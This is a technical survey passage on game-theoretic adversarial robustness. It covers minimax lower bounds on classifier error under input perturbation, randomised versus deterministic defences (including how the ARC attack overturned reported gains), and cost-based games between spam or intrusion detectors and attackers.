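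For more general kinds of input, Pydi and Jog require that every two inputs have a third exactly halfway between them. Otherwise, there may be no input within $\epsilon$ of both partners, even when the partners are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. For instance, if every two different inputs are at distance 1, an attacker with a budget of 1/2 cannot change anything, even though all inputs are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. With the halfway property, the duality gap is still zero, but an exactly optimal region may not exist, in which case the defender can get as close to the optimum as desired but cannot reach it.

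The theorem also covers classes of unequal size. If harmless files outnumber malware 99 to 1, a scanner that calls everything harmless is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, so the minimax value of the overall error is at most 1 per cent, however powerful the attacker is. This low bound is little evidence of security, because that scanner misses all the malware. A scanner's owner would therefore want to give missed malware more weight in the loss.

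### Several classes and other losses

With more than two classes, looking at pairs is no longer enough. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) gives an example with three equally common classes, each consisting of one point in the plane: $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The distance between two points is the sum of the absolute differences in their coordinates, and the budget is 1. The attacker can move all three points to $(0, 0)$, where the classifier can do no better than guess among three labels, so the lowest possible risk is 2/3.

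Considering only pairs of points would give a lower figure. For each pair that can meet, the classifier's chances of labelling the two points correctly can add up to at most 1. A chance of 1/2 for every point satisfies this condition for all three pairs and gives a risk of 1/2. The exact calculation also requires the chances for all three points together to add up to at most 1.

With ten classes, the exact calculation has to consider groups of up to ten inputs, and a large data set has far too many of these to list. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) therefore used only smaller groups. Leaving out the larger groups can lower the result but never raise it, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Solving each pair of classes separately and combining the answers takes even less computation, but it gave a much looser bound.

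*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory from error rates to any loss that is convex in the classifier's predicted probabilities. This includes cross-entropy, which most networks minimise in training. A network that gives the correct label a probability of $v$ has a cross-entropy loss of $-\log v$, so confident mistakes produce large losses. In the three-point example, the best classifier gives each label a probability of 1/3 at $(0, 0)$, and the minimum loss is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. This is the figure to compare with a network's cross-entropy under attack, since the minimum of 2/3 applies only to its error rate.

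García Trillos and García Trillos replace the original min-max problem with a single minimisation. For a finite data set, this is a convex problem with a finite number of variables, which standard software can solve if the set is small enough. The solution also gives a formula for the best classifier. Restricting the conditions to small groups of classes again gives a valid bound that takes less computation.

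### How far trained networks were from the bounds

Bhagoji and colleagues compared their bound with trained networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). In each dataset they used only the classes numbered 3 and 7, with 2,000 training images from each class. They measured the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other, marked the pairs within twice the budget as conflicts, and found the best pairing with a standard algorithm.

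The main tests set a limit, or budget, on the Euclidean length of the change to an image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixels. The networks were trained on adversarial examples and attacked with projected gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that most increases the network's loss. Their errors were above the lower bound, and the gap grew with the budget. Beyond a certain budget, adversarial training no longer converged.

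| Images | Accuracy without an attack (%) | Largest budget at which training converged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.9 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97 | 1.5 |

Training failed at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10, although its two classes are the furthest apart. An attacker needs a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two sets to reduce every classifier to guessing. The gap between the networks' errors and the lower bound was therefore largest on CIFAR-10, where the networks did worst. The true gaps may be larger than measured, because a stronger attack might have raised the networks' errors.

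When the budget limited the largest change to any single pixel, the lower bound on error was almost always zero. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it rose only when the budget reached half the brightness range. It then jumped to 50 per cent, because the attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10, the bound was zero up to a budget of 0.2, but defences at the time had shown robustness only up to 0.1. In 2019, Pydi and Jog found that the bound for CIFAR-10 classes 3 and 5 was still zero at 40/255, five times the common budget of 8/255.

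A bound of zero means that some classifier could label all the images in the sample correctly under any permitted attack. The gap is then the network's entire error under attack, which was large in early results. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), a network learned to classify the whole CIFAR-10 training set correctly under attack, but classified only 47 per cent of attacked test images correctly, the best published result at the time. On MNIST, the same approach reached about 90 per cent, with a much smaller difference in accuracy between training and test images.

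*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 1.0. The training loss under attack went to zero, but accuracy on attacked test images was just above 50 per cent, and below 50 per cent at a budget of 2.0. The lower bound on the loss was zero at both budgets. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 5.0, by contrast, the losses on training and test images were almost identical for networks of three sizes. The medium-sized network had the lowest loss, 0.387 on both sets. Any gap between these losses and the lower bound must therefore come mainly from a failure to fit the training images.

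The 2023 work on ten classes also found a large gap between adversarial training's loss and the lowest possible loss on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even at small budgets. It computed both a lower and an upper bound on the lowest possible loss. Adversarial training's loss was well above even the upper bound, so a loose lower bound cannot explain the gap.

These results are from 2018 to 2023, so they do not show how well today's networks perform. The bounds still apply to newer networks because they depend only on the images and the budget. Where the bound is zero, the gap for a current network is its error under the best attack on it.

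A bound above zero can also reveal a weak test. If a defence's measured error is below the bound on the same images, the tester has missed a better attack.

### What a finite sample can hide

A bound of zero on a few thousand images does not mean that zero error is possible on all images of the same kind. A sample with one cat and one horse will almost certainly contain no conflict, but a larger sample is more likely to include a cat and a horse that are close together.

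On average, the lowest possible error on a sample is no higher than the lowest possible error on the whole distribution. The best classifier for the whole distribution has the same expected error on the sample, but another classifier may fit the sample better. The sample minimum therefore tends to give a cautious lower bound. This bound may be too low to be useful, and it cannot show that a low error is achievable on new data.

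Pydi and Jog warned in 2019 that the bound for the true distribution may be above zero even where the sample bound is zero. They also calculated bounds after replacing each image with a distribution of noisy copies. With a Euclidean budget of 3, the CIFAR-10 bound rose from 0 to 25 per cent. But the standard deviation of the noise was half the average distance between images of the two classes, so the result applies to very noisy images and may not hold for real photographs.

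Kim and Kwon (September 2026) studied how the minimum risk varies from sample to sample. With a fixed limit on the attacker, a tiny change in the data can change it a lot. In their three-point example, moving the third point from $(-1, 0)$ to $(-1 - \frac{1}{n}, 0)$ puts it out of reach of the other two. The attacker can then confuse only the first two classes, and the minimum risk drops from 2/3 to 1/3, however large $n$ is.

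To avoid such jumps, Kim and Kwon replace the fixed limit with a penalty. The attacker maximises the error minus $(d/\epsilon)^p$, where $d$ is the distance the input is moved and $p > 1$. As $p$ grows, the penalty approaches zero for moves shorter than $\epsilon$ and becomes prohibitively large for longer ones, so it acts much like a fixed limit.

For this attacker, they proved two central limit theorems. In the first, the minimum risk in a sample of $n$ inputs is approximately normally distributed around its average, with a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, though that average may be lower than the true minimum. In the second, the distribution is centred on the true minimum, but only for data with added random noise. Both theorems require the dual form of the problem to have a unique solution, which Kim and Kwon proved for two classes under certain conditions.

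They also bounded how much worse a classifier that is optimal for a sample of $n$ examples can be on the whole distribution. With $d \ge 3$ features, the bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so halving the bound would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images. If the images effectively vary in about 20 dimensions, it would take about a million times as many. This is only an upper bound, so the actual error may fall faster.

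### The cost of an attack that more data cannot remove

In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (November 2026), Zhang, Peng and Yang separated the error caused by limited data from the error caused by the attack itself, for an attacker who can move each input by at most a fixed distance $r$.

Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input at $x$ is positive. The number $\beta$ describes how smooth $\eta$ is. The number $\alpha$ describes how rarely $\eta$ is close to 1/2, where the right answer is nearly a toss-up. Suppose the defender has $n$ training examples with $d$ features and uses the best learning method, and that nature picks the hardest distribution with this $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha\beta < 1$ and $\eta$ is equally smooth in every direction, the adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary Bayes error by an amount proportional to

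$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta + d}} + r^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta + 1}},$$

up to constant factors.

With two features, $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, the two terms are $n^{-0.375}$ and $r^{0.75}$. A hundred times as much data makes the first term 5.6 times smaller but does not affect the second, which remains even if the defender knows the distribution exactly. Halving the attacker's limit reduces the second term by about 40 per cent.

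This term arises when the likelier label changes from negative to positive and back within a short distance. A classifier that predicts negative throughout gets many inputs in that stretch wrong even without an attack. A classifier that predicts positive there needs extra boundaries, and the attacker can push nearby inputs across them. The hardest distributions contain many such stretches, with lengths at which the two choices produce about the same error.

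Zhang and colleagues also proved bounds on the excess error under attack that hold for any classifier and distribution. The upper bound is the classifier's ordinary excess error, compared with the Bayes error, plus the probability that an input is close enough to the boundary for the attacker to change its label. The lower bound is half of that sum. In the example with two bell curves, the boundary at 0 has no ordinary excess error, and 24.2 per cent of inputs are within 0.5 of it, so the bounds are 12.1 and 24.2 points. The attack raises the error by 15.0 points.

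If $\eta$ is smoother in some directions than in others, the error from learning depends on an average of its smoothness over the directions, while the error added by the attack depends only on its smoothness in the least smooth direction. Extra smoothness in the other directions therefore makes learning easier but doesn't make the error added by the attack shrink any faster.

### Changes outside the model and classifiers nobody can find

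Like Cherubin's bounds on website fingerprinting, all these bounds assume that the data distribution is fixed except for the changes the threat model permits. They also cover only those changes, so a bound of zero for small pixel changes gives no assurance against an attacker who rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object.

At large budgets, the definition of an error also matters. In these bounds, an answer is wrong if it differs from the label of the original input, even if the attacker has turned a 3 into a genuine 7. Pydi and Jog discuss another definition, which uses the true label of the altered input, so a classifier that always gives the true label has no adversarial risk at any budget. A minimum error of 50 per cent at a large budget may therefore partly reflect pictures that people would also label differently after the attack.

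The theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues covers all possible classifiers, including ones that no practical method could learn. When the bound for a sample is zero, a classifier can achieve it by storing every training image and giving the same label to every image an attacker could turn it into, but this does not help it label new images. They also cite a 2018 result by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn that, for some tasks, a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one from statistical averages of the data alone. A large gap between a network's error and the bound may therefore come from poor training, too little data or a computationally hard problem, and the bound alone is not enough to determine which.

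## When the defender should randomise

The equilibrium in the bell-curve example disappears if the attacker is penalised even slightly for each input they change. The two sides can then keep responding to each other forever, and the defender may do better by choosing between classifiers at random.

The simplest game of this kind is matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Whoever loses would rather have shown the other side, so best responses form a cycle. A player who tosses the coin wins half the time on average, whatever the opponent does.

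### An attacker who pays for each change

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, studied an attacker who may move each input by at most $\epsilon$ and pays a charge $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each input moved. Against a classifier $h$, the attacker chooses the attack $\phi$ that maximises

$$R(h, \phi) - \lambda\, P(\phi \text{ moves the input}),$$

where $R(h, \phi)$ is the error of $h$ under the attack. In a second version of the game, the charge grows with the distance moved.

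This attacker leaves most inputs alone, because moving an input is wasteful if $h$ already misclassifies it or if it is too far from the boundary to cross. The best response is therefore to move only the correctly classified inputs within $\epsilon$ of the boundary, and to push them across.

In the bell-curve example with a budget of 0.5 and a boundary at 0, the attacker pushes positive inputs between 0 and 0.5 to the left of the boundary, and negative inputs between $-0.5$ and 0 to the right. This raises the error to 30.9 per cent, as before. After the attack, every input between 0 and 0.5 is negative and every input between $-0.5$ and 0 is positive, so the defender's best response is to swap the two answers between $-0.5$ and 0.5. The swap cuts the error against this attack to 6.7 per cent, but the attacker can then adapt and fool the new classifier on half of all inputs.

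Pinot and colleagues proved that no deterministic classifier and attack are best responses to each other in this game. The attacker's best response always moves all of one class out of the strip beside the boundary, so the defender does best by changing the classifier's answer there. The proof assumes that both classes can occur anywhere. The argument also needs a classifier that gives both answers, because otherwise there is no boundary to attack.

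An attacker who faces no penalty for moving inputs can shift every input by 0.5 towards the other class, even when the move causes no error. Positive inputs between 0.5 and 1 then land between 0 and 0.5, where the classifier still gets them right. They refill the strip with positive inputs, so the defender has no reason to change the answer there. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial and consider such an attacker unrealistic.

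They also conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence, because a different attack will always be best against the retrained classifier. We cannot infer from this how much damage the new attack would do. There can also be a best defence even when there is no equilibrium. The firm without filter C faces a cycle too, but filter B is still its best choice if it has to commit first.

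### Mixing two classifiers

Pinot and colleagues proved that a random mixture can beat any deterministic classifier $h_1$ when the attacker incurs a penalty for changing inputs. The defender finds the best attack on $h_1$, chooses a best response $h_2$ to that attack, and then uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise. For a fixed penalty per input, the proof requires $\alpha$ to be below 1 but above both $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$.

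In the bell-curve example, suppose the charge is 0.2 and the defender uses the boundary at 0 for 85 per cent of inputs and the swapped answers for the rest. The table gives the attacker's best result, which is the error in per cent minus any charges.

| Defence | Charge of 0.2 | No charge |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0 | 27.9 | 30.9 |
| Answers swapped near 0 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| Mixture, 85 to 15 | 24.2 | 31.5 |

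A move that fools only the swapped classifier succeeds 15 per cent of the time, which is too rarely to justify a charge of 0.2. The attacker therefore ignores that classifier's weaknesses, but the defender still benefits from its correct answers in the strip. Without the charge, the attacker exploits both classifiers, and the mixture does slightly worse than the single boundary. As the charge approaches zero, $\alpha$ must approach 1, and the improvement guaranteed by the proof disappears.

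### Why random strategies close the gap

Meunier and colleagues dropped the charge and let both sides randomise. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over the available classifiers $\theta$. Let $Q$ be any distribution of altered data that the attacker can produce by moving each input, possibly at random, by at most $\epsilon$. Their theorem states that

$$\inf_{\mu} \max_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta, (x, y))\big] = \max_{Q} \inf_{\mu} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta, (x, y))\big],$$

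so the duality gap is zero.

The main assumptions are that the loss $\ell$ lies between zero and some fixed limit and that, for each classifier, it is upper semicontinuous in the input. Upper semicontinuity means that the loss at a point is never lower than the level it approaches along nearby points. For two classes, the error rate of a neural network with continuous activation functions satisfies these assumptions if a tie counts as an error.

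A best attack always exists under these assumptions. The defender may not have a best mixture unless the set of classifiers is finite, but can still get as close to the minimax value as desired.

The theorem holds for any set of classifiers, but the value depends on the set, as in the three-point example. Randomising helps only a defender who commits first, because one who already knows the attack can do as well with a single classifier.

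Meunier and colleagues give a method for finding the best mixture of a finite set of classifiers. It starts with equal weights. Each round finds the best attack on the current mixture, measures each classifier's loss under that attack, and shifts weight towards the classifiers with lower losses. With $L$ classifiers and $T$ rounds, the best mixture found has an adversarial risk within $2\sqrt{L/T}$ of the minimum, plus an allowance for errors in computing the attack. For 10 classifiers and 10,000 rounds, $2\sqrt{L/T}$ is 6.3 percentage points. Finding the best attack is usually NP-hard.

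To train the networks as well as the weights, they repeatedly attack the current mixture and update one randomly chosen network on the resulting examples. Occasionally, they update the weights instead. On CIFAR-10, the mixtures were a little over 1 percentage point more accurate under attack than a network with ordinary adversarial training. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

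This procedure is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed a method in which the attacker also randomises and is more likely to choose altered inputs that produce a higher loss. They proved that an idealised version, which trains in continuous time instead of separate steps, converges to a mixed equilibrium.

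### The 2020 result under a stronger attack

Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture of two neural networks. They trained the first with adversarial training and the second on adversarial examples made against the first, then used the second for 20 per cent of inputs. On CIFAR-10, with a pixel limit of 8/255, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 under an adaptive attack, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26.

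The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD) on the expected loss of the mixture. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this attack can miss input changes that would fool the mixture. Suppose an even mixture of two classifiers has straight decision boundaries that meet at a right angle, an input is 0.8 away from each boundary, and the attacker's budget is 1. A step straight towards either boundary crosses it and fools the mixture half the time. But the gradient of the expected loss points diagonally between the two, and a diagonal step of length 1 gets only 0.71 closer to each boundary, so the attack fails and the mixture appears secure.

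Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack for mixtures called ARC. It takes the networks one at a time, starting with the most probable, and adjusts the change to the input to fool each one. It keeps an adjustment only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. They proved that, for two-class linear classifiers that all get the original input right, ARC will find a permitted change that fools at least one of them if such a change exists. They then trained mixtures by the 2020 method and attacked them both ways. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, when each pixel can change by at most 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others.

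| Images and network | Single network, PGD | Mixture, adaptive PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

The apparent gain of 10 to 15 points became a loss of about 4 to 5 points. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the weights and measured accuracy with ARC, using the first network for every input was always best. The 2020 gain therefore came from a weak attack.

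Running PGD harder would not have revealed this. With ten random restarts, the mixture of ResNet-20s appeared slightly more accurate, at 63.0 per cent, because the change to the input with the highest expected loss is not always the one that causes the most errors. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Heredia, Négrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) presents another attack designed for mixtures.

### Two classes and no limit on the classifier

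Pinot and colleagues proved that randomising helps, while Pydi and Jog proved that for two classes a single deterministic classifier can achieve the minimax value. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this apparent conflict by explaining when each conclusion applies.

Suppose a randomised classifier answers "positive" at $x$ with probability $h(x)$. The defender can run it by drawing a number $t$ evenly between 0 and 1 and answering "positive" if $h(x) > t$. Each value of $t$ gives a deterministic classifier $h^t$. To attack a negative input, the attacker moves it to the place within reach where $h$ is highest. That move is also the best attack on $h^t$ for every $t$, so the attacker loses nothing by not seeing the draw. If $h$ is continuous or takes finitely many values, it follows that

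$$R_\epsilon(h) = \int_0^1 R_\epsilon(h^t)\, dt.$$

The adversarial risk of the randomised classifier is thus an average of the adversarial risks of deterministic classifiers, and at least one of these classifiers has a risk no higher than that average.

In the bell-curve example, the 85-to-15 mixture is equivalent to using a boundary at 0 for 70 per cent of inputs and boundaries at $-0.5$ and $0.5$ for 15 per cent each. The risk is 30.9 per cent for the boundary at 0 and 32.9 per cent for each of the others. The weighted average is 31.5 per cent, so the defender can do better by always using the boundary at 0. This argument fails when the attacker incurs a penalty for each change, because whether a move is worth the penalty may depend on $t$.

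Randomising can still help if the defender has only a limited set of classifiers, since $h^t$ may not be among them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure the benefit with what they call the matching penny gap. For each input, the gap is the probability of drawing a classifier that some change would fool, minus the highest probability that any one change would fool the classifier drawn. The adversarial risk of a mixture equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap. A mixture therefore beats its best member only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk.

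In an extreme case, there is a single input, and each classifier has a straight boundary in a different direction from it, exactly at the limit of the attacker's reach. The attacker can cross any one boundary but never two at once, so every classifier on its own has a risk of 1, while a mixture spread evenly over all directions has a risk of 0.

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), which concerns people who change their own data to get a favourable decision, also gives conditions under which randomising helps. These conditions may hold when no available classifier has a boundary of the right shape, or when the data do not fully determine the correct answer.

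### Making a random defence deterministic

When there are only two classes, the defender can replace a random mixture of networks with a deterministic weighted vote that, with a suitable threshold, is at least as robust. However, the vote requires running every network on every input, while the mixture requires running only one. Randomising may therefore save computation even when it does not improve security.

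Other defences add random noise to the input. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved a limit on how much an attack can harm such a defence. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker's change has a Euclidean length of at most $a$, the adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary risk by at most

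$$2\Phi\left(\frac{a}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $a = \sigma$, this is 38 percentage points. More noise lowers the limit but may raise the ordinary risk. The limit holds against every attack within the budget, provided the attacker cannot see or influence the noise.

Randomised smoothing is, despite its name, the deterministic replacement here. It gives the answer that the classifier would give most often over all possible noise. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed that, for two classes and a suitable threshold, it is at least as robust as a single noisy answer. In practice, the defender has to estimate the most frequent answer by classifying many noisy copies of the input.

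Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, gave a general procedure for making a randomised classifier deterministic while preserving its robustness. Applying it to an existing defence with random filters made that defence more robust against several attacks. They add that for important decisions the same input should always get the same answer.

### Three classes that never all meet

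With three classes, randomising can help even if the defender is free to use any classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues credit *The multimarginal optimal transport formulation of adversarial multiclass classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) with the first such example.

Suppose three equally common classes A, B and C each consist of one point, and the points form a triangle with sides of length 2. The attacker can move each point by at most 1.1. Any two points can meet halfway along the side between them, which takes a move of 1 each. All three cannot meet, because even the centre of the triangle is 1.155 from each point.

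A deterministic classifier gives one label at the midpoint between A and B, so the attacker can make it wrong about at least one of them. The same holds for the other two pairs, so at most one class is safe and the adversarial risk is at least $2/3$. A classifier that always answers A has exactly this risk.

Wherever two classes can meet, a randomised defender can toss a fair coin to choose between their labels. Each class then gets the right label with probability at least $1/2$ wherever the attacker moves it, so the risk is at most $1/2$. No defence can get below $1/2$, because the attacker can move each class to one of its two midpoints at random, and an input at a midpoint is then equally likely to have come from either class.

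The attacker also needs randomness if they have to commit first. An attacker who always sends each of A, B and C to its own fixed place can bring only one pair together, and a defender who knows this will be wrong just a third of the time. Without randomness on either side, the minimax value is $2/3$ and the maximin value is $1/3$. With randomness, both values are $1/2$.

Thresholds no longer help because the attacker has two ways to attack each class. Suppose the defender labels inputs between A and B as A, those between B and C as B, and those between C and A as C. The attacker can then get an input from A misclassified only by moving it towards C. If the defender reverses all three choices, only a move towards B works. As in matching pennies, no single move succeeds against both options.

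The same values follow from the rule that, for any two classes that can meet, the classifier's chances of labelling them correctly sum to at most 1. Summing over the three pairs limits the average accuracy to $1/2$. A deterministic classifier's chances can only be 0 or 1, so its average accuracy is at most $1/3$. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* treats the general case as a linear program. The dual program has the same optimal value and gives the attacker's random strategy.

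Randomising helps only when the budget is between 1 and 1.155. Below 1, no classes can meet and the risk is zero. From 1.155 upwards, all three can meet, as in Kim and Kwon's example, and even a randomised defender has a risk of $2/3$.

Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, showed that when the data consist of separate points, randomising can help only if their arrangement meets three conditions. They also constructed several distributions for which randomising significantly lowers the minimum risk. These results do not establish whether ordinary image collections have such arrangements.

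### A gradient attack and a smoothing defence in equilibrium

Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, studied a defender who cannot change the classifier $f$ but can shift the input before classifying it. The attacker adds a change $a(x)$ to each input and the defender simultaneously adds a shift $v$, each with a length of at most $\epsilon$. The attacker sees $x$, but the defender must choose $v$, or a distribution for it, without seeing $x$.

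The main assumption is that the boundary is locally linear, meaning that it looks flat within $2\epsilon$ of every input. The best attack on any such defence is then to go straight towards the boundary by the full distance $\epsilon$, which is the fast gradient method. An input survives this attack if

$$\mathrm{sign}(f(x))\,\big(f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top v\big) \ge \epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|.$$

An input survives the attack if the defender's shift leaves it at least $\epsilon$ away from the boundary on the correct side. Let $\phi(v)$ be the share of inputs that survive with shift $v$. Pal and Vidal's defence draws at random from the shifts that maximise $\phi(v)$, and it forms a Nash equilibrium with the gradient attack. The accuracy at equilibrium is the maximum of $\phi(v)$.

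The defence that Pal and Vidal call randomised smoothing does not need randomness, because any single shift with the highest $\phi(v)$ does equally well. Suppose the boundary is at 0, 70 per cent of inputs are at $+0.5$, the rest are at $-0.5$, and the attacker and defender can each move an input by up to 1. Shifting everything right by 0.6 protects the inputs at $+0.5$ but misclassifies the others, so accuracy is 70 per cent. Choosing randomly between a left and a right shift would give lower accuracy.

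On pairs of digits from MNIST, the gradient attack cut average accuracy from 99.9 to 53.3 per cent without the defence and to 71.2 per cent with it. PGD did less damage, leaving accuracy at 71.9 per cent without the defence and 94.0 per cent with it. Many-step attacks such as PGD usually do at least as much damage as single-step ones, so the reversal suggests that these figures depend heavily on the linear approximation. The equilibrium also covers only defences that shift the input, and a retrained classifier might do better.

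### When the attacker can see the draw or try again

All these advantages assume that the defender makes the random draw after the attacker has chosen the input, and that the attacker cannot see or influence the draw. In the three-class example, an attacker who learns the result of the coin toss in advance faces a deterministic classifier, and the risk is again at least $2/3$.

The expected error also counts only one attempt per input. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider attackers who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

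$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

In the three-class example, $p$ is $1/2$ for the randomised defence, so at least one attempt succeeds 75 per cent of the time if the attacker makes two, and 97 per cent of the time if the attacker makes five. A classifier that always answers A is always wrong about B and C and never about A, so its risk stays at 67 per cent however many attempts the attacker makes. The randomised defence is therefore better against one attempt and worse against two or more.

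The defender could use a secret key to make the draw depend on the input, so that the same input always gets the same answer. The attacker then can't get a new draw by repeating an input exactly, but can still get one by making a tiny further change to it. Randomising is more useful when each failure sets the attacker back, for instance because the defender blocks the account after one failed attempt.

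Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible in defences that must withstand white-box attackers. They argue that a truly robust defence still works without randomness and is easier to test that way.

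## Spam, intrusion and forgery detectors facing attackers with costs

Disguising an attack often weakens it. A spammer who removes the words a filter looks for may also remove the sales pitch, and a fraudster who keeps payments small to escape notice steals less. Defenders face a trade-off too, because a filter that stops more spam usually blocks more ordinary mail. Blocking ordinary mail hurts the defender without helping the spammer, so the defender's loss doesn't equal the attacker's gain and the game is not zero-sum.

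### A filter that spammers can evade with weaker spam

Suppose strong spam does 6 units of damage if it gets through, weak spam does 2, and spam that the filter catches does none. A firm can run no filter, a loose filter that catches only strong spam, or a strict filter that catches both kinds. Both filters also block some ordinary messages by mistake, and these false alarms add a loss of 1 for the loose filter and 4 for the strict one. The table gives the firm's total loss per piece of spam.

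| Defence | Weak spam | Strong spam | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Loose filter | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Strict filter | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No filter one time in three, otherwise loose | 8/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 |

A firm that tests its filters only on strong spam will choose the loose filter and expect a loss of 1. Spammers then switch to weak spam, and the loss rises to 3. Against weak spam the firm would do best with no filter at all, but spammers would then do better with strong spam again, so the best responses form a cycle. If the firm has to commit to a single filter, the loose one is still the best choice, with a worst-case loss of 3.

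The firm can guarantee a lower average loss by choosing at random. If it uses no filter with probability $p$ and the loose filter otherwise, it loses an average of $3 - p$ against weak spam and $1 + 5p$ against strong spam. Both equal 8/3 at $p = 1/3$. No mixture can guarantee less, because if spammers send strong spam one time in six, the firm loses an average of 8/3 with either no filter or the loose one, and 4 with the strict one.

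The spammers care only about the damage. Against this mixture, weak spam always earns them 2, and strong spam earns 6 one time in three, which also averages 2. They have no reason to change their behaviour, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium even though the game is not zero-sum. The loss from false alarms depends only on the filter, so we can add it to the spammers' payoff, which makes the game zero-sum without changing either side's best responses.

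At this equilibrium the firm catches only one piece of spam in nine, so the attack success rate is 89 per cent. But the filter reduces the damage per piece from 6 to 2, mainly because strong spam no longer gives the spammer a higher payoff than weak spam. When attacks differ in how much damage they do, the success rate alone can understate how well a defence works.

### From one reply to an equilibrium

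*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives each side its own payoffs, including a cost to the spammer for changing a message's features. An equilibrium was too hard to compute, so the paper lets each side adapt once. The defender trains a classifier on unaltered data, works out the attacker's best response, and then deploys the classifier that best counters that attack. In spam experiments, this classifier greatly outperformed one trained in the usual way.

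The same procedure would go wrong in the filter example. If spammers start with strong spam, the firm first chooses the loose filter. The spammers' best response is weak spam, so the firm ends up with no filter. It expects to lose 2 but loses 6 once the spammers respond again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that a real attacker seldom knows the classifier perfectly. They also described a simple cost for disguising an attack,

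$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|,$$

where $x^a$ is the message the attacker would ideally send, $x$ is the message actually sent, and $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit.

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) had the defender commit first, choosing the classifier's weights in anticipation of the attacker's reply. In the filter example, a firm that commits first and can't randomise chooses the loose filter and loses 3. In related work with Kanzow, they let both sides move at once and found conditions under which a single equilibrium exists without randomness. These models fix the form of the classifier in advance, for example as a logistic regression, and optimise only its weights, so they leave open whether a different kind of classifier would do better.

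### Threshold rules on the attacker's reward

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, put no restriction on the classifier. A share $p$ of users are attackers. An attacker chooses a behaviour $v$, such as a number of connections to a server, while ordinary users choose theirs with probabilities $P_N(v)$. The classifier $c$ gives 1 for behaviours it flags and 0 for the rest. The attacker's payoff is

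$$U^A(v, c) = R(v) - c_d\,c(v),$$

where $R(v)$ is the reward from the attack and $c_d$ is the cost of detection. The defender's payoff is

$$U^D(v, c) = -U^A(v, c) - \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa} \sum_{v'} P_N(v')\,c(v'),$$

where $c_{fa}$ is the cost of one false alarm. The factor $(1-p)/p$ is the number of ordinary users per attacker.

With 101 possible behaviours, there are $2^{101}$ possible classifiers. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender loses nothing by considering only 102 of them. These are the rule that flags nothing and the threshold rules, which flag every behaviour whose reward to the attacker is at least some number $t$.

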